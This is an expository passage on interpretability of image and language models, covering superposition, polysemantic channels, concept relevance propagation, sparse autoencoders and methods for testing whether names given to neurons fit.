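If only wheels are present, the activations are (1, 0). The network then computes 1 for wheels and −0.5 for each of the others, and sets the negative values to zero, so it recovers the features perfectly. If both wheels and scales are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers each at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as for a picture with none of them.

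How well this arrangement works depends on how often the features occur together. The alternative is to give wheels and scales a neuron each and ignore petals. If each feature is independently present in 5% of pictures, the average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004 for the triangle and 0.05 for the alternative. If each is present in half the pictures, the error is about 0.56 for the triangle and 0.5 for the alternative. Overlapping directions therefore give a lower error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures.

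Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Larger layers can store many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

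The triangle shows why features overlap, but its neurons can have negative activations, unlike channels that pass through a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to represent ten features in a layer of five neurons with a ReLU. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron in the best solution represented a single feature. When the features were somewhat rarer, some neurons still represented a single feature, but two neurons shared three features: one feature activated both neurons, and the other two each activated only one. An ActMax gallery for either of those two neurons could show two unrelated things. When each feature was present only 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic.

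These networks are far simpler than an image classifier, and Elhage and colleagues say that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Each ReLU network they describe is the best of 1,000 they trained, so an ordinary training run might give a different result. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a study of small networks with 1,000 features, reports that frequent features tend to be better represented and that the amount of superposition depends on weight decay, a training setting that usually keeps weights small.

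A channel can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with wheels producing activations of (1, 0.5) and scales producing (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the next layer can still separate the features exactly by subtracting half of one activation from the other. Elhage and colleagues argue that a ReLU encourages features to align with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

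Chance may also play a part. A network starts with random weights, and one neuron may happen to respond slightly to two useful features. If both responses reduce errors, training could strengthen both, even though other neurons are free. If ten features each settled on one of 100 neurons at random, there would be a 37% chance that at least two shared a neuron. Elhage and colleagues' results give this idea some indirect support, since they found that training had trouble moving from one arrangement of features to another and often ended in one that was not the best.

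These explanations can all be true of the same network, but they have different implications. If a lack of room is the cause, a wider layer should contain fewer polysemantic channels. If chance is the cause, training the network again from different random weights should group different features in the same channel. Elhage and colleagues found that the grouping in their small networks was far from random and depended strongly on which features tended to occur together. Dreyer and colleagues hypothesize that several circuits, each a chain of connected neurons that detects one feature, meet at the same neuron. This is compatible with any of the three causes, because it describes how a neuron comes to respond to several things but doesn't explain why training produced that arrangement.

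### What mixing does to a relevance score

The small network from earlier shows how a polysemantic channel affects a CRP report. Its first hidden neuron, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), had an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6 for output A. Suppose x₁ is evidence of a car and x₂ is evidence of a scaly texture, and someone has named the h₁ channel "car" after looking at its examples. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, 4 of the 6 units of relevance trace back to the car and 2 to the texture. A report that credits all 6 units to "car" overstates the car's contribution through this channel by 50%.

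The error can change the order in which the explanation ranks concepts. If another channel responded only to roads and had a relevance of 5, "car" would rank above "road", although the car's part of h₁ is only 4.

The name would be completely wrong for some pictures. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, the picture contains no evidence of a car, but h₁ still has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6. The report would again list "car: 6", although all of that relevance would come from the texture.

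The relevance score of 6 is correct, because the layers above receive only an activation of 3 from this channel, which doesn't indicate whether a car or a texture caused it. The mistake is in the channel's name, and the score doesn't support the explanation that the network made its decision because of a car. Other channels may also allow the layers above to distinguish the two causes. In the small network, h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) is 3 in the first picture and 0 in the second.

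Hesse, Fischer and colleagues expect superposition to combine mostly things that rarely appear in the same picture, such as a beak and a car mirror. If they are right, a channel's relevance will usually come from one meaning at a time. A split such as 4 and 2 will then be uncommon, and the more common mistake will be to attribute all the relevance to the wrong meaning. Channel 350 may be an exception, because cars and coarse patterns can easily appear together, for example when a car is parked on a cobbled street.

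Mixing also affects totals over many pictures. If the channel had a relevance of 6 in each of ten pictures of cars and ten pictures of reptiles, someone who added up the scores would credit cars with 120 instead of 60.

### What heat maps and class-specific examples recover

The parts of a CRP report other than the name and the number can correct some of these errors. In the small network, the conditional heat map for h₁ is (4, 2) in the first picture, which shows exactly how much came from each input. In the second picture it is (0, 6), so a reader would see that the "car" channel used no evidence of a car.

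In a photograph, this check again works only if the two things occupy different pixels. In the cobbled street photograph, the reader could add up the relevance over the car and over the stones separately, but could not separate the two if the car itself had the rough texture.

Choosing examples from one category at a time can reveal responses that an ordinary gallery misses. An ordinary gallery for channel 350 might show only cars, but one limited to "alligator" would show reptiles. Achtibat and colleagues used this method on a channel that responds to thin white lines. For safes, whistles and can openers, the most relevant pictures contained watermarks. For pumas the channel responded to whiskers, and for spider webs to the web itself. The channel is arguably broad rather than polysemantic, since "thin white lines" covers all of these. Even so, Achtibat and colleagues warn that removing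 it to stop the network from using watermarks could harm the classification of categories that have a legitimate use for it.

The method can only separate meanings that belong to different categories. If a channel responded to both limousines and the wet roads they drive on, both might support the category "limousine", and choosing examples by category would not separate them.

A gallery of the images that activate a channel most can also miss a meaning entirely. Suppose cars produce activations of up to 10 in a channel and scales never produce more than 8. If the dataset contains a few hundred pictures of cars with activations above 8, a gallery of twelve will show only cars. Dreyer and colleagues note that people can overlook one meaning of a neuron when another is more dominant, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that even many examples may show only one of a polysemantic neuron's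 concepts. Galleries for particular categories reduce the problem, but someone has to choose the categories. Achtibat and colleagues show the three that use a channel most, so a meaning that contributes a little to fifty other categories would not appear.

The method is least reliable when the network makes a mistake. Suppose the network classifies a lizard as a limousine because the lizard's skin activates channel 350. A reader who wants to know what supported "limousine" would naturally look at the channel's gallery for that category. It will show limousines, because the reptile pictures that would explain the mistake belong to other categories. The heat map would still mark the lizard's skin, so a careful reader would notice that the examples don't match it, but would have to look elsewhere for the reason. One option is to trace the channel's relevance to the layer below, where the lizard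 and the limousines may have activated it through different channels.

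## Splitting channels and using directions instead

Some researchers split a polysemantic channel into parts with one meaning each, based on which channels in the layer below activated it. Others stop using the channel as the unit of explanation and look for directions, or groups of directions, that match concepts better.

### Sorting pictures by what activated the channel

PURE, the method that Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides a channel's example pictures according to which lower-layer neurons activated the channel:

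1. Collect the 100 pictures that activate the channel most.
2. For each picture, start a backward pass at the channel and record how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation. Each picture now has a list of numbers.
3. Sort the lists into a fixed number of groups with k-means, a standard procedure that repeatedly assigns each list to the nearest group centre and then moves each centre to the average of its group.
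4. Treat each group as a "virtual neuron" with its own gallery.
5. For a new picture, compute the same list and assign the picture to the nearest centre.

If lizards activate channel 350 through the same lower channels as alligators do, PURE would group a lizard with the reptiles even if the network had misclassified it as a limousine. The reader would then see the correct half of the gallery.

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One channel responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. In the ResNet-50, splitting a channel's examples into two groups produced noticeably more uniform sets for a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 channels. This suggests that most channels in this layer are not strongly polysemantic, although three of the five the researchers picked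 at random had more than one meaning.

The researchers compared PURE with a simpler method that groups pictures by the activations of the whole layer, and scored the groups with the CLIP measure described earlier. PURE's groups were more uniform and further apart than those based on activations. They were nearly as good as groups made with DINOv2, a separate image model that the researchers applied directly to the cropped pictures as an ideal case. The result held for all three networks and for two to five groups.

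This is likely because a layer's activations depend on everything in the picture. Channel 1028, for instance, responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its examples also contain boats or airplanes, which change the layer's activations but don't contribute to this channel's activation. PURE's backward pass mostly filters out the effects of these objects.

CLIP is an imperfect way to evaluate the groups, though. Channel 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. Dreyer and colleagues point this out and suggest testing the groups with people.

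PURE also can't establish that a channel is polysemantic, because k-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests and would split even a channel that responds only to seashores. And because PURE assigns each picture to only one group, it can't divide a channel's relevance between two meanings that occur together. In the small network from earlier, the "car" and "texture" inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h₁. If the group centres were (3, 0) for cars and (0, 3) for textures, PURE would assign this picture to the cars, and an explanation would credit all 6 units of h₁'s relevance to them instead of 4 to the car and 2 to the texture.

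### Rewriting the network

PURE's virtual neurons are only a way of sorting pictures. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse and colleagues split a polysemantic channel into real channels, each of which a researcher can visualize or switch off.

They start with the channels that their cosine-similarity measure, described earlier, classifies as polysemantic. Each of these channels is relevant to at least two categories, meaning that it receives more than 3% of its layer's relevance in at least 75% of each category's training pictures. In a layer of 2,048 channels, 3% is about 60 times the average share. To check the measure's cut-off, they looked up the category names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Nearly all category pairs below the cut-off were also far apart in WordNet.

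For the channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, the method inserts a layer with three channels in place of the original:

- The clock channel keeps the original's connections except those from lower channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
- The cauliflower channel keeps everything except the connections that matter mainly for clocks.
- The shared channel keeps only the connections that belong to neither.

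Shared connections appear in both the clock channel and the cauliflower channel, so the network adds these two channels and subtracts the shared one. Suppose that, in a picture of a clock, digits contribute 5 to the original channel, cauliflower florets contribute 0 and a shared edge pattern contributes 1, for a total of 6. After the split, the clock channel has a value of 6, the cauliflower channel 1 and the shared channel 1, so the network recovers the original value with 6 + 1 − 1 = 6.

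Since the layers above receive the same value as before, the network's predictions and accuracy should not change. Hesse and colleagues rely on this argument and don't report a separate accuracy measurement. The argument works only if the network combines the three values before applying a ReLU, because setting a negative value to zero first could change the total.

They tested the split on new pictures from the two categories and averaged the results over all the polysemantic channels they had found. The table gives the activations as percentages of the original channel's activation.

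| Pictures from | Channel for concept 1 | Channel for concept 2 | Shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first category | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| The second category | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The new channels clearly separate the two categories. If the reconstruction were exact, each row would add up to 100% after subtracting the shared channel, but the rows add up to 105% and 104%. The difference is small, and Hesse and colleagues don't explain it.

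The test is also fairly easy. The method chooses which connections to remove by how well the resulting channels separate the two categories used in the test, and the researchers left out pictures in which the original channel received 3% of the relevance or less. A clock channel that doesn't respond to cauliflowers might still respond to something in a third category.

The method can find a channel's meanings only if they belong to different categories and the channel has a large effect on both. Channel 350 has a 0.8% share for the ambulance picture, so it would probably not count as relevant to ambulances. Hesse and colleagues handle two concepts at a time and expect the method to work better in later layers, where concepts correspond more closely to categories.

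When the method applies, it handles mixed pictures better than PURE does. If someone split h₁ into one channel for x₁ and another for x₂, LRP would give 4 units of relevance to the first channel and 2 to the second.

### Building directions from clusters

Splitting a channel doesn't help when a concept is spread over several channels. If twenty channels respond to fur, splitting each one leaves at least twenty partial fur detectors, while a direction can combine them into a single detector.

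In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony et al. (2023) start from a single channel but end with directions that involve the whole layer. For each of the 100 pictures that activate the channel most, they record the average activation of every channel in the layer, which gives 2,048 numbers per picture in the Inception V3 layer they studied. They then group pictures with similar activations. Unlike PURE, their method doesn't need the number of groups in advance, because it merges groups until they are further apart than a chosen distance. After removing outliers and groups of fewer than five pictures, they average the activations in each remaining group and scale the average to length one to get a concept vector.

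One channel's top pictures showed apples, sports and, in three cases, a net-like pattern. The method produced one vector for apples and one for sports, and dropped the nets because there were too few. For another channel, which responded to many kinds of elliptical shapes, it produced a single vector.

The chosen distance partly determines how many concepts the method finds. A third channel responded to underwater scenes, and the method either split these into scuba divers and general scenes or kept them together, depending on the distance. O'Mahony and colleagues consider this a useful way to control how fine the concepts are. But their finding that most of the channels they analysed were at least somewhat polysemantic therefore also depends on how finely they chose to divide the pictures.

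Eight people, three of them experts in the field, evaluated the concept vectors. They were shown pictures for one vector with a picture from another mixed in, and they found the intruder every time. They also agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. These results are excellent, but the test was small, with ten questions about the highest-scoring pictures. As with BERT, a direction can have coherent top pictures without being a special unit of meaning.

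This is the kind of activation-based grouping that PURE outperformed. If most of the apple pictures also contain leaves, the apple vector will probably include channels that respond to leaves, even if they were unrelated to the original channel.

### Choosing directions by relevance

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) choose directions based on what the network uses for its predictions. Each of their subspaces (a set of directions together with all their weighted combinations) has the role of a channel in CRP.

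The method adds a "virtual layer" that rotates a layer's activations and then rotates them back. The two rotations cancel out, so the network's output doesn't change. Between them, each activation corresponds to a direction instead of a channel, so LRP can assign relevance to directions.

In the small network, both hidden neurons have an activation of 3, and their relevances for output A = 2h₁ + h₂ are 6 and 3. We can replace the two neurons with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles and have length one.

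- The activation along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 3 = 4.2. Along (0.8, −0.6) it is 0.6.
- The output's weights, 2 and 1, become 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2 along the first of these directions and 1 along the other.
- Multiplying activations by weights gives relevances of 8.4 and 0.6, which again add up to 9.

In a deeper layer, the output isn't a simple weighted sum of the activations, so Chormai and colleagues use each neuron's relevance divided by its activation in place of the weight. If a is the list of activations, c is the list of these ratios and the columns of the matrix Uₖ are the directions in subspace k, the subspace's relevance is

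Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc).

The total relevance is the same for any complete set of directions at right angles, so CRP's mask works on directions as well as on channels. Assuming that each channel carries one concept is a choice of unit, and someone who rejects it can keep the attribution method. But LRP provides no basis for choosing the unit. For example, a score of 9 can be divided into relevances of 6 and 3 for two neurons or 8.4 and 0.6 for two directions, and both divisions are equally valid.

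Chormai and colleagues therefore need another way to choose directions, and they propose two methods. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance for a category. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several subspaces, favouring those that are highly relevant for some pictures and much less so for others, while preventing nearly all the relevance from concentrating in one subspace. For VGG-16's "basketball" category, four subspaces produced separate heat maps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

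To test PRCA, the researchers removed patches of a picture in the order that a heat map ranked them and measured how quickly the model's score for the category fell. Lower results are better because they mean the score fell faster. In one version of VGG-16, the result was 5.36 for the best single direction's heat map, 7.67 for the most relevant channel's and 9.28 for a random direction's. The result for an ordinary LRP map, which uses the whole layer, was 5.97. This suggests that a single direction can capture most of what the layer contributes to a category, while a single channel usually can't. PRCA also did better when the researchers compared several directions with the same number of channels.

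For DRSA, they divided the layer into four parts and removed the top patches of all four heat maps together, so the score is better when the parts mark different places in the picture. The table gives results for the same network with LRP and with Shapley values, which assign relevance by averaging the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

| How they divided the layer | LRP | Shapley values |
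|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 5.97 | 5.54 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 |
| Groups of channels that match a labelled concept | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| Subspaces chosen by activation | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Subspaces chosen by relevance (DRSA) | 2.81 | 2.52 |

DRSA did best with both LRP and Shapley values. With LRP, the groups of channels from Network Dissection beat random subspaces, as one would expect if channels match concepts better than random directions do. With Shapley values, random subspaces beat the groups of channels, although Chormai and colleagues could test only ten pictures per category with that method. The test also doesn't measure whether a subspace carries one concept that a person could name. A subspace for a dog's colour and another for its texture would mark the same pixels and score badly, even if both were clear.

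A subspace can represent a feature spread over many channels, such as a watermark. VGG-16 uses watermarks with Chinese characters as evidence for the category "carton", and one of DRSA's four subspaces for that category responded mainly to them. About 91% of the time, its relevance was higher for a random picture with a watermark than for a random picture without one. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures from other categories, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting this subspace's unusually high relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 points but required pictures with artificial watermarks.

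DRSA fits these subspaces to one category or a small set of categories. Channel 274 is the same channel whether it supports "dog" or "cat", but a subspace fitted for cats may have no counterpart among those fitted for dogs. A researcher also has to fit the subspaces before explaining anything, and four large subspaces per category give a much coarser explanation than 512 channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

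A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions for a whole layer, usually many more than the layer has neurons. It is a small network that someone trains on the activations of the model they want to explain. One part, the encoder, turns the layer's activations h into a longer list of feature activations z. The other part, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

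ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU that sets most feature activations to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, and often adds a penalty for having many active features. Some versions, called TopK SAEs, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

If channels are polysemantic because of superposition, an SAE could undo the superposition. In the earlier triangle example, an encoder with three features recovers wheels, scales and petals from two neurons. An SAE has to learn the features' directions from the activations alone.

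In the same example, errors arise when wheels and scales are both present. The layer's activations are then (0.5, 0.87), and the recovery step finds each feature at half strength. Rebuilding the activations from these features and their directions gives (0.25, 0.43), half the original values. A trained SAE might do better than this simple rule, but in a real model some error remains.

CRP's mask can also be applied to SAE features, as long as the explanation accounts for the SAE's reconstruction error. In language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds this error back as a separate term and holds it fixed, so that the model's output doesn't change. The relevance can then be divided among the features and the error. Relevance assigned to the error is the part of the decision that no feature explains.

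The reconstruction error can be large when learned features replace much of a model's computation. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, trained cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks. Its best transcoder for GPT-2 Small, a small language model, used 79 active features on average and reached 59% token accuracy, which presumably means it predicted the same next word as the original model 59% of the time. An SAE on a single layer should cause less error because errors don't build up over many layers. Using channels avoids this kind of error because nothing has to be reconstructed.

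### Features that change with the random seed

SAEs start from random weights, so two trained on the same model and data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such SAEs for several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their features when they had 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% when they had about 33,000 features and were trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

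Training more SAEs didn't solve the problem. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were not obvious junk, and some had explanations that predicted well when they would be active. A researcher who trains one SAE may therefore miss features that another would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations but not a list of the features the model uses.

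However, the overlap depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared.

The best defense of SAEs is that the features that disappear matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is much higher than 30% partly because they required only the decoder directions to match, and probably also because they used smaller SAEs and a different model.

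Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable features were active at 0.44% of the positions in the text, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To compensate for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more.

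Stable and unstable features also differed in meaning. Automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often represented phrases and broader meanings. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. The SAEs seemed to divide this subspace along different directions, much as different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same map.

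Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable features to build a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Instability is thus partly avoidable, but this method requires training several SAEs.

For a CRP-style explanation, this suggests reporting only stable features, or summing relevance over the subspace that the unstable ones share. Otherwise, two researchers explaining the same prediction by the same model could name different features because their SAEs started from different random seeds. Channels don't have this problem, since the network fixes them, but a channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers is still hard to name.

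### The case for keeping neurons

Many researchers adopted SAEs because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to give compact explanations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tested this belief.

The researchers used a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", a language model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". They ranked the model's neurons by how much they contributed to this preference, then kept only the top ones and set the others to their average activations. If the preference survived, the top neurons were enough to produce it. They also did the reverse, replacing the activations of the top neurons and keeping the rest. If the preference then disappeared, the selection had missed little that mattered to it.

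In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, averaged over four versions of the task. Reaching the same result took about as many SAE features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, even when the comparison used an SAE with 65,000 features.

The result depended on where in the network the researchers looked. A feed-forward block applies a function to each neuron separately, then mixes the resulting activations into the block's output. Using the neurons before mixing required about a hundredth as many units as using the outputs after it. Arora and colleagues suggest that applying the function to each neuron separately encourages features to align with neurons, while nothing encourages them to align with individual outputs. In the image classifiers that CRP explains, a ReLU also acts on each channel separately, which fits with the result of the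 rotation test.

The result also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, a common alternative to LRP, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, whose rules are similar to AttnLRP's, so some of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from a poor way of ranking neurons. The researchers applied RelP to both neurons and SAE features, which shows that one can change the units without changing the attribution method.

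Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore get as much as they can from neurons before training SAEs. Using neurons requires no extra training or memory for a second set of weights, and it introduces no reconstruction error. They say new methods for learning features should at least be compared with neurons.

However, the neurons in a small circuit may each have more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and cooking recipes could be very useful for choosing "are", and it would score as well on the test as one that responds only to plural nouns. The grammatical task contains no recipes, so it wouldn't reveal the neuron's other role. The 200 neurons are good evidence that attribution can find the important units, but they don't show whether a name for each unit would be accurate on other text.

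Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the names fit. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using neuron descriptions written by a language model, they chose 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then amplified, suppressed or reversed each group's activations. For five of the six groups, this changed the tested model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

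Changing the activation of one neuron, described as responding to "is" when the text is about state capitals, was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions tested. This is good evidence that descriptions of some single neurons predict what they do, at least on questions of this kind. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and these are only 9% of the 257 that the method ranked as important. The other 234 may have clear meanings too, but an explanation that named only the 23 would leave them out.

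## How to test whether a name fits a channel

CRP provides pictures for each channel, but a person or another model has to name it. VGG-16 has more than four thousand channels in its convolutional layers, and naming them all by eye would take a long time, so researchers have written software to do it. The third premise of the argument is that the names fit, whether a person or a model chose them.

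### How software chooses a name

Automatic methods differ mainly in where they get their words. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, compare several, including these three:

- INVERT uses pictures that people have already labelled. It picks the label whose pictures the channel best separates from all the others.
- CLIP-Dissect needs only a list of words. CLIP estimates how well each word matches each picture, and the method picks the word whose estimates best match the channel's activations.
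- MILAN has no list. An image-to-text model writes a description of what activates the channel.

SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced, builds on CRP. It names a channel in six steps:

1. Find the pictures that activate the channel most, usually about 30.
2. Compute the channel's CRP heat map for each picture and crop away the parts with less than 1% of the highest relevance.
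3. Use CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and average the embeddings. CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures and phrases with similar meanings.
4. Do the same for every label on a list, using several phrasings, such as "an image of a close-up of fur".
5. Measure the cosine similarity between the channel's embedding and each label's. Subtract the similarity to the same phrasings with the label left out.
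6. Give the channel the label with the highest result, or no label if the result is below a threshold (0.025 in one experiment).

Suppose the similarity is 0.26 for "fur", 0.22 for "grass" and 0.21 for the phrasings without a label. Subtracting the last value leaves 0.05 for "fur" and 0.01 for "grass", so the channel gets the name "fur". If "fur" weren't on the list, the channel would stay unnamed.

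Leaving a channel unnamed can be useful. In a ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues examined by hand the channels that mattered for the category "ox" but matched nothing on their list. They found channels for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the training pictures. A method that always picked the nearest word would have obscured these concepts by giving the channels more ordinary names. Names in the same network can also be uncertain. The paper describes neuron 179 of one layer as "long fur" in one passage and as "Indian person" in another, though this may just be a misprint.

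The list also limits how specific a name can be. It included "dog" but no breeds, so a channel that responded only to poodles could at best be labeled "dog". Of the 2,048 channels in the network's last layer, 146 received that label.

### Too broad or too narrow

We can say that a channel fires on a picture if its activation is above some threshold. A name is too broad if it fits pictures on which the channel doesn't fire, and too narrow if the channel fires on pictures that the name doesn't fit.

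Suppose a channel fires on 100 pictures, all of dogs. The dataset contains 1,000 animals, including 200 dogs, of which 40 are poodles. The channel fires on all 40 poodles.

| Name | Share of firings that the name fits | Share of pictures with the name that make the channel fire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Dog | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Poodle | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The last column is Network Dissection's overlap score, computed over whole pictures instead of pixels. "Dog" scores highest, but half the dog pictures don't activate the channel, so a name like "long-haired dog" might fit even better.

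If a researcher shows people the channel's top fifteen pictures and asks whether "animal" describes them, they will say yes every time, as they will for "dog". This test can't distinguish the two names because it leaves out the 900 animals that don't activate the channel. The human check of Network Dissection's labels worked this way, so we can learn little from it about how many of the accepted labels were too broad.

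Earlier sections contain examples of both failures. The name "digital clock" is too narrow for the channel that responds to clocks and cauliflowers. "Border Collie" is too broad if a Leonberger in the picture stops the channel from activating, because the name still applies to pictures that contain both dogs.

The first two columns of percentages are usually called recall and precision, but researchers disagree about which is which. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats the name as a predictor of the channel, so recall is the share of firings that the name fits. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the channel as a predictor of the name, so it swaps the two terms.

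### Scores that miss one of the failures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts 19 earlier evaluation methods into one framework. Each method uses two lists with an entry for every picture, pixel or word. One list records how strongly the unit responded, and the other records whether the name applies. A metric turns the two lists into a score. The methods differ in their metric, their dataset and the source of the second list, which can be human raters, existing labels, another model's predictions, or pictures generated to match the name.

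To test the metrics themselves, the researchers took names that fitted well and damaged the second list in two ways. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of the labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding new ones to random pictures, which imitates a name that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases.

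The table shows what would happen to the "dog" labels in the example.

| Metric | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that the name fits | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of pictures with the name that make the channel fire | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Overlap | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Only the overlap score falls both times. The researchers ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. Five of the 18 metrics passed: overlap, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

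Several popular metrics failed, including the share of firings that a name fits, which raters measure when they look only at top pictures. Doubling the labels by adding random ones never lowered this share. Correlation passed on all the pictures or a random sample, but failed when half the sample came from the top pictures, a common shortcut in work on language models. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

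The main cause of failure is that most concepts are rare. Suppose the dataset in the dog example has 100,000 pictures, and we score a name by accuracy, the share of pictures on which the name and the channel agree. "Dog" is wrong on 100 pictures, so its accuracy is 99.9%. "Poodle" is wrong on only 60 and scores slightly higher. A name that applied to no picture would be wrong on 100 and tie with "dog". Even "animal" would reach 99.1%.

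The tests are only a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, mostly the output neurons of classifiers. They rated each metric on how reliably it scored correct names above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, overlap 0.81, and the share of firings that the name fits 0.67. Correlation probably did better than overlap because it uses the strength of each activation, while overlap counts only whether the channel fired. But output neurons are trained to match named categories, so the ranking could be different for channels in the middle of a network.

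The better metrics require people to look at more pictures. To measure the share of firings that a name fits, people only have to look at the pictures that make the channel fire. To find out whether the name is too broad, they also have to search the rest of the dataset, where most pictures have nothing to do with the name. The researchers knew of no study with human raters that had used a metric that passes both tests.

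### Testing names on generated pictures

Kopf and colleagues avoid the search by generating pictures that match the name. For a channel named "submarine", their CoSy benchmark uses an image generator to make pictures of submarines, runs them through the network, and compares the channel's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the channel more than a randomly chosen control picture does. A useless name should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The other score measures how far apart the two sets' average activations are.

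Kopf and colleagues checked the method by applying it to output neurons of four networks. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The networks responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs of the same category, though slightly more strongly to the generated pictures.

They then tested names for 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage here because it also chooses names by AUC. MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a picture, so its low score may partly reflect the image generator's limits. But a person wouldn't learn much from such descriptions either. In a ResNet-18, every method generally scored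 worse towards the lower layers.

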